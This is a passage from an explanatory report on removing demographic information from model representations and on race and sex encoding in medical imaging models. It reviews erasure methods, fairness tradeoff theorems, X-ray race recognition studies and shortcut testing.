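The fairness measure compares men and women in the same occupation. If the classifier recognises 80% of female surgeons and 90% of male surgeons, the gap for surgeons is 0.10. The studies square the 28 gaps, average them and take the square root, which gives large gaps extra weight.

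| Method | Occupation accuracy, before | Occupation accuracy, after | Gap, before | Gap, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nullspace projection | 80.9% | 75.2% | 0.184 | 0.095 |
| LEACE, before refitting the occupation classifier | 79.3% | 77.3% | 0.198 | 0.084 |
| LEACE, after refitting it | 79.3% | 78.1% | 0.198 | 0.158 |

At first, LEACE seems to lose less accuracy and leave a smaller gap in how the occupation classifier treats men and women. But when Belrose and colleagues refitted the classifier to the edited representations, most of the gap came back, even though no linear probe could detect gender in those representations.

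A likely reason is that LEACE equalises the average representations of men and women across the whole dataset, whereas the gap compares men and women within each occupation. The averages for female and male surgeons can still differ if differences in other occupations cancel this out. Ravfogel and colleagues anticipated this problem and trained each gender classifier on people from a single, randomly chosen occupation, which may explain why their gap stayed low even with a newly fitted occupation classifier.

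### What equal averages leave behind

One number per person is enough to show the limit of linear erasure. In two equally large groups, half of group A has the value −1 and the other half has +1, while everyone in group B has 0. Both groups average zero, so LEACE has nothing to remove and returns the data unchanged.

A linear probe can't learn anything useful here. If it gives everyone a 50% chance of belonging to A, its average logarithmic loss is 0.693. Suppose it instead treats higher numbers as evidence for A, using the number itself as the log-odds. The loss falls to 0.313 for people at +1, rises to 1.313 for people at −1, and stays at 0.693 for group B, so the average rises to 0.753. Treating lower numbers as evidence for A raises the average loss in the same way.

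Distance from zero nevertheless separates the groups perfectly, because it is 1 for everyone in A and 0 for everyone in B. A neural network needs only two hidden units to compute this distance, one that passes on positive numbers and one that passes on negative numbers with the sign reversed. This is why a small network could recover gender from word vectors after 35 rounds of projection. X-ray models have the same weakness, and sex and race can still be recovered from them after linear removal.

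Even without a neural network, decisions can also be unequal. If a bank used this number as its credit score and approved everyone above 0.5, it would accept half of group A and nobody in group B. As in the earlier lending example, average scores can mislead because a cutoff is a nonlinear step. The same cutoff correctly identifies the group of 75% of people. This is consistent with the theorem, which covers convex losses, not the share of correct answers at a chosen cutoff.

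### When the attribute and the target are correlated

If more women than men are nurses, the fact that someone is a nurse is evidence of their gender, so even a method that perfectly erased gender would also erase some information about who is a nurse.

Zhao and Gordon (2019), in *Inherent Tradeoffs in Learning Fair Representations*, calculated a minimum cost. Their result concerns a yes-or-no target, two groups, and a classifier that predicts "yes" equally often in both, a condition known as demographic parity. Under these assumptions:

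error rate in group 1 + error rate in group 2 ≥ difference in base rates

The base rate is the share of a group whose true label is "yes". In the US census data that Zhao and Gordon used, 31.0% of men and 11.3% of women earned at least $50,000. If a classifier predicts a high income for 20% of each group, it must be wrong about at least 11.0% of men, because it labels too few of them as high earners, and at least 8.7% of women, because it labels too many. These two minimum error rates add up to 19.7 percentage points, which is the difference between the base rates. The minimum total is the same if the classifier predicts a high income for both groups at any other shared rate between 11.3% and 31.0%, and higher if the shared rate is outside that range.

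If representations contain no information about the group, every classifier that uses them meets this condition, because its inputs have the same distribution for both groups. If the groups' prediction rates still differ somewhat, the minimum falls by that difference.

This matters less in practice than the theorem might suggest, at least on the census data. The errors of an ordinary network already summed to 27.5 points, well above the minimum. Moderate adversarial training cut the difference in predicted high incomes from 18.9 points to 3.2 and raised the sum of errors only to 29.5. Making the penalty ten times as strong reduced the difference by only another 0.4 points but raised the sum of errors to 36.0.

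The theorem also assumes the labels are correct. For the bank in the first section, the minimum error is 20 points, which is the gap in its past approvals between two equally qualified groups. Any departure from those past decisions counts as an error, even though some departures would correct the bank's bias.

The result covers complete removal, but He and colleagues also prove a related result for linear erasure, which explains what is left behind when the target remains predictable. Suppose that 50% of women and 10% of men in a dataset are nurses, and that a linear score averages 1 for nurses and 0 for everyone else, regardless of gender. Women then average 0.5 and men 0.1. Linear erasure requires these averages to be equal, so it could add 0.4 to every man's score. Both genders would then average 0.5, but male nurses would average 1.4 and female nurses 1.0, so anyone who knows that a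 person is a nurse could learn something about their gender from the score.

Any other adjustment would either leave a difference of this kind in at least one occupation or remove the linear difference between nurses and everyone else. The adjustment also makes the target harder to predict, because female nurses are now only 0.6 points above men who are not nurses, down from a full point. In Ravfogel and colleagues' experiments on tweets, erasure lowered sentiment accuracy from 76% to 75% when positive and negative tweets contained equal shares of the two dialects. When one dialect made up 80% of the positive tweets and 20% of the negative ones, accuracy fell from 84% to 67%, although the gap between the dialects also shrank from 0.45 to 0.15.

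He and colleagues propose a variant of LEACE that equalises the groups' average representations within each value of the target. Male and female nurses would have the same average representation, as would men and women in every other occupation. The representation still reveals that a nurse is more likely to be a woman, but so does the occupation alone. In their tests on images, the variant recovered most of the accuracy lost to LEACE on a medical task where the attribute and target were strongly correlated. Computing the formula requires labels for both the attribute and the target, but applying it does not. Like LEACE, it protects only against linear probes.

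### Nonlinear erasure in 2025 and 2026

Belrose and colleagues doubted that anyone could block every nonlinear attacker without destroying useful content, unless they knew in detail how the data was generated. In principle, a representation could contain an attribute in an encrypted form that no feasible probe would find. Several groups have still tried to block nonlinear attackers. *Shielded Representations* (2023) kept the repeated projections but replaced the linear classifiers with neural networks, and used the networks' gradients to decide what to remove from each representation.

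*Nonlinear Concept Erasure* (Saillenfest and Lemberger, 2025) still calls the task "largely an open problem". Saillenfest and Lemberger look for a projection that gives the two groups the same distribution, not just the same average. They use a distance between distributions that is zero only if the two are identical. This would handle the example with −1, 0 and +1, where the averages agree but the distributions don't. Matching distributions closely does not guarantee exactly equal averages, so they apply a version of LEACE before their own projection.

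Akbari, Afshari and Boddeti (2026), in *Obliviator Reveals the Cost of Nonlinear Guardedness in Concept Erasure*, found that the best earlier methods they tested left a good deal of information about the sensitive attribute in the text representations. They used several nonlinear classifiers to try to recover the attribute after erasure and reported the most successful one. On biographies and tweets, that classifier was 8 to 14 percentage points more accurate than always guessing the more common group. Their method, Obliviator, reduced the classifiers' accuracy to about chance. It removes the attribute in many small steps, using a measure of statistical dependence that can detect nonlinear relationships.

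The loss of accuracy depended heavily on the model. Completely erasing gender from BERT's representations of the biographies lowered occupation accuracy considerably. With DeepSeek-LLM-7B, a larger language model, the drop was mild when Obliviator could use the occupation labels. Akbari and colleagues infer that the trade-off reflects how a particular model has entangled gender with occupation, and not necessarily a link in the real world. That seems right for the part of the loss that a better model or method can avoid, but Zhao and Gordon's minimum loss applies to every model.

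The newest method recovers much of the accuracy lost on BERT. In *Principled Nonlinear Concept Erasure and Steering*, Simai, Ravfogel and Shaham (2026) train an encoder to compress each representation and a decoder to rebuild the original from the compressed version and the person's gender. The decoder receives gender separately for the same reason as in Song and Shmatikov's information method. A penalty discourages any statistical dependence between gender and the compressed version, which is the erased representation.

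On BERT, the new method kept occupation accuracy at about 74% while reducing gender accuracy to around 56%, roughly chance, without using occupation labels. At the same level of erasure, Obliviator kept occupation accuracy at about 61% with those labels and 56% without them. The new method hid gender less well in LLaMA-3.2-1B, where a probe still predicted it with about 63% accuracy at the setting that kept occupation accuracy at 81%.

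Simai and colleagues also prove that if the decoder rebuilds every original perfectly and the compressed version is fully independent of gender, then no probe can recover gender and no other information is lost. Ordinary training guarantees neither condition. The theorem also assumes that gender is independent of everything worth keeping, which is false for biographies because some occupations have far more women than others. Simai and colleagues found in simulations that small violations of this assumption do only a little damage, which may be why the method works as well as it does.

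Even a representation that is completely independent of gender can reveal it to someone who knows the person's occupation. He and colleagues give an example with two fair coins, one standing for the target and the other for the attribute. A representation that records only whether the coins match reveals nothing about the attribute on its own, but anyone who also knows the target can work out the attribute exactly. When target and attribute are correlated, any representation that is independent of the attribute and still useful for predicting the target must leak some information in this way.

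By late 2026, a developer can remove the linear trace of an attribute exactly on the data at hand, and can often bring known nonlinear attacks close to chance with a moderate loss of task accuracy. No method is guaranteed to stop untested attackers on real text. The evidence is also narrow, because Obliviator and the method of Simai and colleagues were both evaluated mainly on the same biographies and tweets, which cover two genders and use two dialects as a proxy for race. Simai and colleagues warn that erasure does not guarantee fairness and that incomplete erasure can give a false sense of protection.

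## Race recognition in X-rays and other medical images

In *AI recognition of patient race in medical imaging*, Gichoya, Banerjee and colleagues (2022) showed that standard neural networks can recognise a patient's race very well from medical images. Radiologists have generally believed that nobody can do this, and that race therefore plays no part in reading an image. Human readers can, however, often guess someone's gender from a biography or dialect from a tweet.

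The researchers used nine datasets. Three of them, from Boston (MIMIC-CXR), Stanford (CheXpert) and Emory University in Atlanta, contained about 680,000 chest X-rays of 209,000 patients. A fourth dataset contained mammograms of 27,160 patients at Emory. The other five contained chest CT scans or X-rays of the neck or hand, and each had fewer than 1,000 patients.

The researchers used patients' self-reported race as labels. They define race as a social, political and legal construct, distinct from genetic ancestry. They make this distinction because discrimination depends on how people see themselves and how others see them, while the people who make medical decisions almost never know a patient's ancestry. The chest X-ray networks classified patients as Asian, Black or White, and the networks for other images classified them only as Black or White. The study left out Hispanic patients because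 the datasets recorded them inconsistently, and left out groups such as Native Americans because they had too few patients.

The researchers tested each network on new patients from the dataset it was trained on. They also tested the chest X-ray and CT networks on data from other hospitals.

| Images | AUROC for race, same dataset | AUROC for race, other hospitals |
|---|---|---|
| Chest X-rays | 0.97 to 0.99 | 0.91 to 0.98 |
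| Chest CT scans | 0.96 | 0.87 and 0.90 |
| Mammograms | 0.81 | – |

The tests at other hospitals matter because a network that relied on a quirk of one hospital's images, such as a metal marker that staff place in the corner, would do badly elsewhere. The lowest chest X-ray score, 0.91, was for Asian patients at Emory, who made up less than 4% of the patients there.

### Networks trained to find disease

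All these networks were trained to predict race. Their scores prove that the images contain information about race, but a network trained to find pneumonia might ignore it. *Reading Race* (Banerjee, Bhimireddy and colleagues, 2021), an earlier version of the study, includes a separate test of this that is not in the main tables of the journal article.

The team trained a network on MIMIC-CXR to detect 14 groups of findings, such as pneumonia and an enlarged heart. They then froze the network and trained a new final layer to predict race. The AUROC was 0.80 for Asian patients, 0.86 for Black patients and 0.84 for White patients. A second network, which had learned to recognise 1,509 individual patients, gave 0.90, 0.83 and 0.87 for the same groups, respectively. The same type of network reached 0.95 for Black patients when the team trained all of it to predict race.

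Networks trained to detect disease therefore encode race, though less of that information is easy to recover. Pretraining on ImageNet may account for part of this, as in some of Song and Shmatikov's experiments, but the preprint has no baseline that would show how much. Encoding may also vary between datasets. Gichoya and colleagues discuss another team's network, which was trained on MIMIC-CXR and CheXpert and then had its final layers adjusted using 1,296 X-rays from elsewhere. It recognised race with an AUROC of only 0.66 (confidence interval 0.54 to 0.79).

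Banerjee and colleagues conclude from their test that networks are likely to "incorporate these cues in their decision making". The test can't support that conclusion, because it measured whether the networks encode the cues, not whether they use them.

### What the networks might be seeing

Gichoya and colleagues tested possible explanations for the signal in two ways. They checked how well a suspected feature predicted race on its own, and they removed the feature or held it constant to see whether a network could still recognise race.

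Body build seems unlikely to explain these results, because body mass index alone predicted race with an AUROC of only 0.55. Image networks still scored between 0.92 and 0.99 when the researchers compared only patients with a similar body mass index. For mammograms, breast density and age together reached 0.61, compared with 0.81 for networks using the images.

Some diseases are more common in some racial groups, so a network might recognise the disease and guess the race from it. Models that predicted race from the diagnostic labels alone scored at most 0.61. Among patients whose X-rays showed nothing abnormal, the image network still scored 0.91 to 0.95, about as well as on everyone. The researchers' best model using age, sex, disease and body build together scored 0.65, while image networks scored above 0.95.

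One result fits this account less well. When the researchers trained a network on MIMIC-CXR data with an equal distribution of diseases, its AUROC for Black patients was only 0.75. The article reports this figure in a table but does not discuss it in the main text. Balancing a dataset usually means discarding patients, and a smaller training set could have lowered the score. But the drop could also mean that disease contributes more than the labels suggest. For example, a label records only whether a patient has an enlarged heart, while the image also shows how large it is.

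Gichoya and colleagues accept that many features together may be partly responsible. Weak features can add up quickly. Suppose that each feature has an AUROC of 0.61 by itself, that the features are independent, and that each follows a normal distribution with the same spread in both groups. The AUROC of *n* such features combined is:

Φ(√*n* × Φ⁻¹(0.61))

Here Φ(*z*) is the share of a standard normal distribution below *z*, and Φ⁻¹ is its inverse. Since Φ⁻¹(0.61) is 0.279, ten features give Φ(0.88) = 0.81, and 54 features give 0.98. Real features overlap, so a network would normally need more of them. Still, an X-ray contains a great deal of detail, and showing that each known feature is weak does not rule out that the network combines many weak ones.

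Bone density was another possible explanation, because Black patients have denser bones on average and dense bone looks bright on an X-ray. The researchers capped the brightness of every pixel at 60% and trained new networks on the capped images. These networks still recognised Black patients with an AUROC of 0.96 on MIMIC-CXR and 0.945 on CheXpert, although the researchers could not check whether some bone remained visible. They also considered whether a lifetime of discrimination and environmental stress might leave visible traces. If so, race should be easier to recognise in older patients, but the networks did about equally well at every age.

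Next, they filtered the images to separate coarse patterns, such as the outline of the chest, from fine ones, such as texture. Networks given only the coarse patterns predicted race well until the images were severely blurred, and networks given only the fine patterns did so even when the radiologists on the team could no longer tell that the image was an X-ray. Shrinking the images to 160 by 160 pixels left the AUROC above 0.95, and recognition was still better than chance at 4 by 4 pixels.

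The signal is also spread across the image, though not evenly. Banerjee and colleagues divided each X-ray into a grid of nine squares and trained networks to separate White patients from everyone else. The AUROC stayed at 0.90 or 0.91 whichever square they blanked out. When they kept only one square, the AUROC was 0.87 or 0.88 for the top row, 0.81 or 0.82 for the middle row, 0.75 for the bottom corners and 0.60 for the bottom centre. Their claim that a single square is almost as good as the whole image in most cases seems fair only for the top row.

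In a later study, *Ability of artificial intelligence to identify self-reported race in chest x-ray*, Burns, Zaiman and colleagues (2023) counted how many pixels in each image had each shade of grey and gave a model only those counts, without the pixels' positions. The model predicted race with an AUROC of 0.77, so part of the signal remains even when no anatomy is visible. The mix of greys depends on the patient's body, but it can also depend on the scanner and its settings.

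The way staff take the images may vary with patients' race and so help networks recognise it, although Gichoya and colleagues had argued that such differences could not explain their results. Networks still recognised race when all the images came from one hospital or one type of equipment. They also wrote that staff had imaged all patients in MIMIC-CXR and CheXpert in the same places and by the same procedures, "presumably independently of race". But Sutariya and Petersen (2026), in *The Impact of Preprocessing Methods on Racial Encoding and Model Robustness*, cite research in which technical settings such as the view position contributed heavily to race recognition. Even with a single machine, staff usually image standing patients from back to front and bedridden patients from front to back. If patients of one race more often arrive seriously ill, the view position will carry information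 about race.

### Heart ultrasound and confounders

Duffy, Clarke and colleagues (2022), in *Confounders mediate AI prediction of demographics in medical imaging*, obtained much weaker results from heart ultrasound. They trained networks on 99,909 videos from Stanford and tested them there and at Cedars-Sinai, a hospital in Los Angeles. For sex, the AUROC was 0.93 at Stanford and 0.85 at Cedars-Sinai. For race, it was 0.71 to 0.74 at Stanford and 0.63 to 0.71 at Cedars-Sinai. A network trained at Cedars-Sinai on the same view of the heart scored 0.54 to 0.60 for race and 0.84 for sex.

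To find out where this limited ability came from, Duffy and colleagues built datasets that linked race to sex to varying degrees. At one extreme, half of the White patients and half of the others were men. In an intermediate dataset, 80% of the White patients were men and 80% of the others were women. At the other extreme, all the White patients were men and all the others were women. They did the same with age, split at 65.

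As the link between race and sex grew stronger, the AUROC for race rose from 0.53 to 0.85. At the extreme, recognising race and recognising sex are the same task, and the network did about as well as one trained to recognise sex. In the reverse experiment, the researchers varied the link with race in datasets for predicting sex or age, and the AUROC stayed between 0.80 and 0.84. A network that has learned to recognise sex can appear to recognise race only if the two are linked in the same way among the test patients, so a high score of this kind would disappear in a population where race and sex are unrelated.

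Illness could work in the same way. At Cedars-Sinai, the records listed chronic kidney disease for 41% of the Black group and 25% of the White group, and the rates of most other diagnoses also differed by race. Many of these conditions change how the heart looks on an ultrasound. A simple model given only the diagnoses separated White patients from the rest with an AUROC of 0.62, slightly better than the network trained on Cedars-Sinai videos.

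The experiment by Duffy and colleagues does not refute the X-ray results. X-ray networks kept an AUROC above 0.9 at other hospitals, and the confounders that Gichoya and colleagues could measure did not come close to explaining this performance. Duffy and colleagues write that they cannot generalise their results to other kinds of image. Their experiment shows that a network can score 0.85 on race without learning anything about race itself, and nobody has identified the features responsible in X-rays. They also warn that careless reports of such results could suggest that races are biologically distinct, a false belief that has caused several mistakes in medicine.

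The source of the signal affects what a developer can do about it. If it were a marker in the corner of the image, the developer could crop it out. If it consists of signs of age, build and illness, removing it would also remove information needed for diagnosis.

### A comparison with radiologists

Gichoya and colleagues relied mostly on the general belief that radiologists cannot recognise race. In *Demographic bias of expert-level vision-language foundation models in medical imaging*, Yang, Liu and colleagues (2025) asked three radiologists, each with more than ten years' experience of chest imaging, to judge the sex, age group and race of patients from 480 MIMIC-CXR images. The images were chosen so that every group was equally common. The radiologists received no other information about the patients and no practice at the task.

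The researchers compared the radiologists with CheXzero, a model trained on X-rays paired with written radiology reports, without separate disease labels. A linear probe on its representations had an AUROC of 0.92 for recognising women, 0.94 for patients aged 18 to 40 and 0.78 for Black patients. The radiologists did fairly well on sex, much worse on age and only marginally better than guessing on race.

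The comparison was not quite even, because the probe learned from labelled examples and the radiologists had none. With similar training, people might be able to learn to see what the model detects. The important result for oversight is that experienced radiologists working as they do now cannot be expected to notice race in an X-ray.

CheXzero can also compare an image with a sentence, so an attacker could infer sensitive attributes without a trained probe, much as Rubab and colleagues used phrases to search face embeddings. When Yang and colleagues used sentences that stated a patient's sex, age or race, the model identified most groups better than chance, though less well than the probe did.

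### Why clinicians may not notice a bias

Gichoya and colleagues write that the ability to predict race is "itself not the issue of importance". A correct guess about a patient's race does no harm by itself. But they see "an enormous risk for all model deployments in medical imaging", because networks learn race so easily that many diagnostic models probably encode it, and because clinicians cannot see race in the images. Many products could be affected. According to MIT's *Study reveals why AI models that analyze medical images can be biased*, the US Food and Drug Administration had approved 882 medical devices with AI by May 2024, 671 of them for radiology.

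The 2021 preprint, whose authors include the Australian radiologist Lauren Oakden-Rayner, illustrates the oversight problem with an extreme example. Suppose a model used the race it inferred from images to misclassify every Black patient. The radiologists checking its work could not see race in the same images, and they do not usually have access to patients' racial data, so they would have no way to tell that the errors all affected one group.

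Explanations of the model's output might not help either. A heat map that highlights the parts of an image a model relies on can reveal a shortcut, such as a marker in the corner. Banerjee and colleagues made heat maps for their race-recognition networks and asked five radiologists to examine them, but no region stood out consistently.

This argument counts most against relying on case-by-case checks. A radiologist who reads an X-ray carefully may still spot a visible pneumonia that the model missed, but each miss will look like an ordinary mistake. Finding the pattern requires comparing many cases and knowing the patients' races. Both versions of the study therefore recommend auditing models by race, sex and age, and including self-reported race in medical imaging datasets where possible. This is the opposite of fairness through unawareness, because a hospital that deletes race from its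 records loses the data it needs to detect the bias.

The 2022 article states that it "did not establish new disparities in AI model performance by race". It relies on earlier research, which found that chest X-ray models wrongly labelled Black and female patients as healthy more often than White and male patients. The article also suggests that models "appear to make use of this capability" to produce different health outcomes. This could explain the earlier findings, but none of the article's experiments tested whether a diagnostic model uses race.

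### Removing the signal from the image

Race recognition also makes it harder to share images anonymously. The *Summary of the National Cancer Institute 2023 Virtual Workshop*, on removing identifying information from medical images, describes race recognition as a new challenge and notes that it works even on photographs of images on display. Deleting a patient's name and racial data from the file does not remove the signs of race in the pixels.

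One possible remedy is to change the image. If a change removes the signal, no later layer of the network can encode it and no attacker can recover it. The erasure methods for text could not guarantee this. Gichoya and colleagues doubted that changing the image would work for race. Adding noise lowered the AUROC only to 0.74–0.80, and blurring lowered it to 0.64–0.72. In the preprint, they add that degradation strong enough to hide race often left images too poor for a radiologist to use for diagnosis.

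Wang, Kuo and colleagues (2024), in *Drop the shortcuts*, had more success with augmentation, which means training a network on randomly altered copies of its images. They rotated chest X-rays by up to 90 degrees in either direction, slanted them, shrank them to as little as 40% of their size and applied a fisheye effect. When they trained and tested networks to recognise race from the distorted images, the AUROC fell from 0.937 to 0.712 for Asian patients, from 0.954 to 0.826 for Black patients and from 0.950 to 0.821 for White patients. The AUROC for sex fell only from 0.992 to 0.986.

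Networks trained on distorted images to find disease also encoded less demographic information, and their average AUROC on that task fell only from 0.744 to 0.724. It is less clear that the distortion made them fairer. The average gap in error rates between racial groups shrank from 5.5 percentage points to 5.2, but the confidence intervals (1.0 to 10.0 and 0.7 to 9.7) overlap almost completely. The gap between men and women shrank proportionally more, from 2.7 points to 2.1, even though networks could still recognise sex almost perfectly in the distorted images, so hiding the attribute may not be what reduced the gaps.

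Sutariya and Petersen tested three other changes to the images. Masking blanks out everything except the lungs and a margin around them. Cropping cuts the image down to a rectangle that contains the lungs. CLAHE evens out the contrast in each small part of the image. For each method, they trained disease networks on MIMIC-CXR five times and probed them for race. They then repeated the tests on CheXpert.

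| Method | Race AUROC, MIMIC-CXR | Race AUROC, CheXpert | Disease AUROC, MIMIC-CXR | Disease AUROC, CheXpert |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No change | 0.639 | 0.623 | 0.764 | 0.742 |
| Masking | 0.630 | 0.566 | 0.759 | 0.696 |
| Cropping | 0.641 | 0.593 | 0.763 | 0.738 |
| CLAHE | 0.642 | 0.624 | 0.765 | 0.738 |

None of the methods made much difference to race recognition on MIMIC-CXR. On CheXpert, masking reduced it most but clearly worsened diagnosis. Cropping reduced it by about half as much and worsened diagnosis very little, so Sutariya and Petersen recommend cropping.

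The unchanged images already gave a race AUROC of only 0.639, far below the 0.80 to 0.86 that Banerjee and colleagues had found in their disease network. Sutariya and Petersen had left out side views, kept one image per patient and used mild augmentation, which they describe as ways to reduce the risk of bias. They also tested on a set with equal numbers of positive cases of each disease from each racial group, which would have made illness less useful as a clue to race. This balancing can't be the whole explanation, because the score was similar on the CheXpert images, which they did not balance in this way. The two studies also used different racial categories, so their figures are not strictly comparable. Still, ordinary choices about data may matter more than any of the three methods.

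Models that encoded race less strongly did not reliably perform more equally across racial groups. On CheXpert, the average difference in disease AUROC between racial groups was 0.078 with unchanged images and 0.079 with masking, the method that hid race best. The difference fell to 0.071 with CLAHE, which did not hide race at all, and to 0.068 with cropping.

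## Whether diagnostic models use the race, sex and age they encode

Race recognition worried Gichoya and colleagues partly because researchers had already found that chest X-ray models make different errors for different groups of patients. In *Underdiagnosis bias of artificial intelligence algorithms applied to chest radiographs* (2021), Seyyed-Kalantari, Zhang and colleagues trained networks on MIMIC-CXR, on CheXpert, on a dataset from the US National Institutes of Health (NIH), and on all three combined (707,626 images). One of the labels in these datasets is "No Finding", meaning that the X-ray shows no disease. They defined the *underdiagnosis rate* as the share of ill patients to whom a network gives this label. They chose this error because a hospital might use such a network to decide who sees a doctor first, and an ill patient labelled healthy would go to the back of the queue.

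On MIMIC-CXR, the rate was higher for women, Black and Hispanic patients, patients under 20, and patients on Medicaid, the US public insurance for people with low incomes. People who belonged to two of these groups often had even higher rates. Women and younger patients also had the highest rates on CheXpert and the combined data, but on the NIH data, men and patients over 80 had the highest rates. The NIH hospital admits only patients with illnesses it is studying, and the over-80 group in its data was very small.

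In groups with more underdiagnosis, the networks less often labelled healthy patients as ill. Seyyed-Kalantari and colleagues take this as evidence that the networks were not simply less accurate for these groups, since that would have raised both error rates. A network might recognise Black patients and label them healthy too readily, but a network that ignored race could produce the same pattern if ill Black patients were younger or had milder disease. The labels are also uncertain, because software extracted them from radiologists' reports, and either the software or the radiologists may have missed more illness in some groups.

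### What a probe can establish

To explain why a probe cannot decide between these causes, Glocker and colleagues imagine a graph of points that are either blue or orange, and either crosses or circles. A network learns to classify the colours, and an auditor wants to know whether it uses the shapes. There are three possibilities:

- Unrelated tasks: colour depends only on a point's horizontal position and shape only on its vertical position. The network needs to keep only the horizontal position, so a probe for shape fails.
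- Shared features: colour and shape both depend on both positions, but in different combinations. A probe for shape succeeds, although shape is irrelevant to colour. The credit model in the first section, which added two numbers whose difference revealed sex, was of this kind.
- Shared answers: most blue points are crosses and most orange points are circles. Whatever helps with one task helps with the other, and the network may well use shape to predict colour.

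A failed probe suggests that the tasks are unrelated, but a successful one doesn't show whether they use the same features or only have correlated answers. Glocker and colleagues compare the probe to a medical test that never misses a case but has an unknown rate of false alarms.

They then showed how easily the false alarms arise. They took four networks, froze them and trained a new final layer on each to recognise race in CheXpert images. These are the AUROCs:

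| What the network had learned before | White | Asian | Black |
|---|---|---|---|
| Disease, from all patients | 0.78 | 0.80 | 0.78 |
| Disease, from White patients only | 0.77 | 0.79 | 0.79 |
| Everyday photographs (ImageNet) | 0.77 | 0.79 | 0.78 |
| Nothing (random weights) | 0.70 | 0.75 | 0.67 |

The ImageNet network had never processed an X-ray, yet race could be predicted as accurately from its representations as from the disease network's. A score near 0.8 is therefore not evidence that disease networks learned race while learning to diagnose, though the comparison does not prove that they ignore race.

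### Gaps that come from the test patients

Glocker and colleagues also checked how much of the underdiagnosis gap came from the choice of test patients. Black patients in CheXpert are on average five to eight years younger than the other groups. Disease is less common in younger people, so a network that treats signs of youth as evidence of health will wrongly clear more Black patients, even if it has no information about race. They therefore redrew the test sets so that the racial groups had equal sizes, similar ages and equal rates of disease. They kept one cutoff for all patients, which flagged 20% of those without the label in question.

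| Test data and measure | White, original | Black, original | White, rebalanced | Black, rebalanced |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CheXpert, ill patients labelled "No Finding" | 20% | 23% | 20% | 20% |
| MIMIC-CXR, ill patients labelled "No Finding" | 19% | 25% | 20% | 21% |
| CheXpert, pleural effusions detected | 77% | 71% | 78% | 72% |
| MIMIC-CXR, pleural effusions detected | 84% | 79% | 85% | 80% |

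Rebalancing nearly eliminated the gaps for "No Finding". Networks trained on one dataset and tested on the other had shown the same gaps, which also suggests that the test patients, rather than something peculiar to the training data, produced them. Rebalancing did not change the gap for pleural effusion (fluid around the lungs).

The effusion gap reflects slightly lower accuracy for Black patients on CheXpert, but not on MIMIC-CXR. On MIMIC-CXR, the network detected fewer effusions in Black patients but also gave them fewer false alarms (16% against 22%). It was equally accurate for both groups, but in effect had a higher threshold for flagging Black patients. On CheXpert, the drop in false alarms was too small to make up for the missed effusions. Glocker and colleagues suggest that label errors, which rebalancing cannot correct, may be one cause.

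Rebalancing helps to explain a gap but does not make it harmless. If a hospital's Black patients really are younger than its other patients, the network will still miss more of their illnesses.

The researchers looked for use of race more directly by finding the directions in which patients' representations varied most. In the disease network, the main direction separated ill patients from healthy ones. Younger patients clustered with the healthy, but there was no visible pattern by race or sex. When the researchers trained a network to predict disease, race and sex together, race and sex became prominent along different directions from disease, and diagnosis did not improve. This suggests that the disease network may contain features that can also predict race and sex without relying on either to make its diagnoses. However, the researchers also used statistical tests, which showed a shift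 in the effusion scores of Black patients, and they caution that plots can miss weak relationships.

The same team found a more worrying result for a *foundation model*, a large model that other developers reuse for their own tasks. *Risk of Bias in Chest Radiography Deep Learning Foundation Models* (Glocker, Jones and colleagues, 2023) examines one trained on more than 800,000 chest X-rays. When the team compared patients by sex and race along the three directions most closely related to disease, 10 of the 12 comparisons showed significant differences, against four of 12 for the ordinary disease network. In disease detectors built on the foundation model, a combined score for detection and false alarms was 10.7% to 11.6% below average for effusion in Black patients, even with rebalanced test data. The ordinary network had smaller gaps. But the study tested only one model of each kind, so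 it can't show that the encoded differences caused the larger gaps.

### Shortcut testing

A better way to test for cause is to change how strongly a network encodes an attribute and see whether its errors change too. In *Detecting shortcut learning for fair medical AI using shortcut testing*, Brown, Tomasev and colleagues (2023) did this as follows:

1. Give the disease network a second output that predicts the patient's age.
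2. Train both outputs together, and choose how the age output affects the layers they share. A positive setting makes the network encode age more strongly. A negative one penalises features that reveal age, as in adversarial censoring.
3. Repeat this with 25 settings and five random starts, which gives 125 networks.
4. Freeze each network and measure how well a new final layer predicts age.
5. Check whether networks that encode age more strongly also have error rates that vary more with age.

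Brown and colleagues count an effect as a shortcut if it makes a model less fair without making it considerably more accurate. By this definition, using an attribute like age is not always a shortcut, because age has a real connection with many diseases.

They first tested detection of effusion in the NIH data, where patients with effusion were on average only three years older than the others. They then removed some patients to create a biased training set, with an age gap of 11 years, and a balanced one with almost no gap. In the table, a positive correlation means stronger encoding went with greater unfairness.

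| Target and attribute | Training data | Correlation | Statistically significant |
|---|---|---|---|
| Effusion, age | Original | 0.22 | Yes |
| Effusion, age | Biased | 0.67 | Yes |
| Effusion, age | Balanced | −0.12 | No |
| Enlarged heart, race | CheXpert | 0.47 | Yes |
| Acne, age | Skin photographs | 0.18 | No |

How strongly the networks encoded age indicated very little about how much they relied on it, which depended on whether their training data were biased. Among networks that encoded age equally well, predicting it to within about nine years, error rates changed by an average of 1.6% per decade of age for those trained on balanced data and 47% for those trained on biased data.

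For enlarged hearts, several networks that encoded race less strongly were fairer than the original and just as accurate, so the original's dependence on race had no benefit. In the acne example, patients with acne were almost 19 years younger than the others, and the network encoded age strongly and missed more acne in older patients. But changing how strongly it encoded age did not reliably change that gap. Brown and colleagues conclude that a shortcut was probably not the main cause, and that acne may look different in older people. I would not put much weight on the contrast with effusion, since the correlation of 0.18 for acne is close to the 0.22 that counted as a shortcut for effusion.

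The method detects whether a shortcut is present but does not measure how much harm the shortcut does. It also depends on the penalty changing only the encoding of the chosen attribute, but a penalty on age may also remove signs of disease that are more common in older people.

### Unbalanced training data in brain scans

Achara, Puyol Anton and colleagues (2025), in *Invisible Attributes, Visible Biases*, also deliberately created a misleading correlation, in brain MRI data. They trained two kinds of network to distinguish people with Alzheimer's disease from healthy people. In the biased training sets, most of the people with Alzheimer's were of one sex and most of the healthy people the other. The test sets had the opposite pattern, so a network that used sex as a shortcut would often be wrong.

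The networks performed clearly worse than those trained and tested on consistent data, especially at recognising Alzheimer's. A similar experiment with race showed a weaker effect, but the dataset had too few Black participants to make the imbalance as large. Performance can drop in this way even if a network never uses sex as a shortcut. If it sees very few women with Alzheimer's, it may fail to learn what the disease looks like in women.

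To separate these explanations, the researchers ranked brain regions by how much each network relied on them. They then compared the consistent disease network's ranking with that of the biased disease network and with that of a network trained to recognise sex. The two sets of differences had correlations of 0.59 to 0.85, so biased training seems to have shifted the disease network towards regions that reveal sex. But both sets subtract the same baseline, which by itself creates some correlation. A test that allowed for this was significant for only one of the two biased datasets. The evidence for a sex shortcut is therefore good but not conclusive, and the evidence for a race shortcut is weak.

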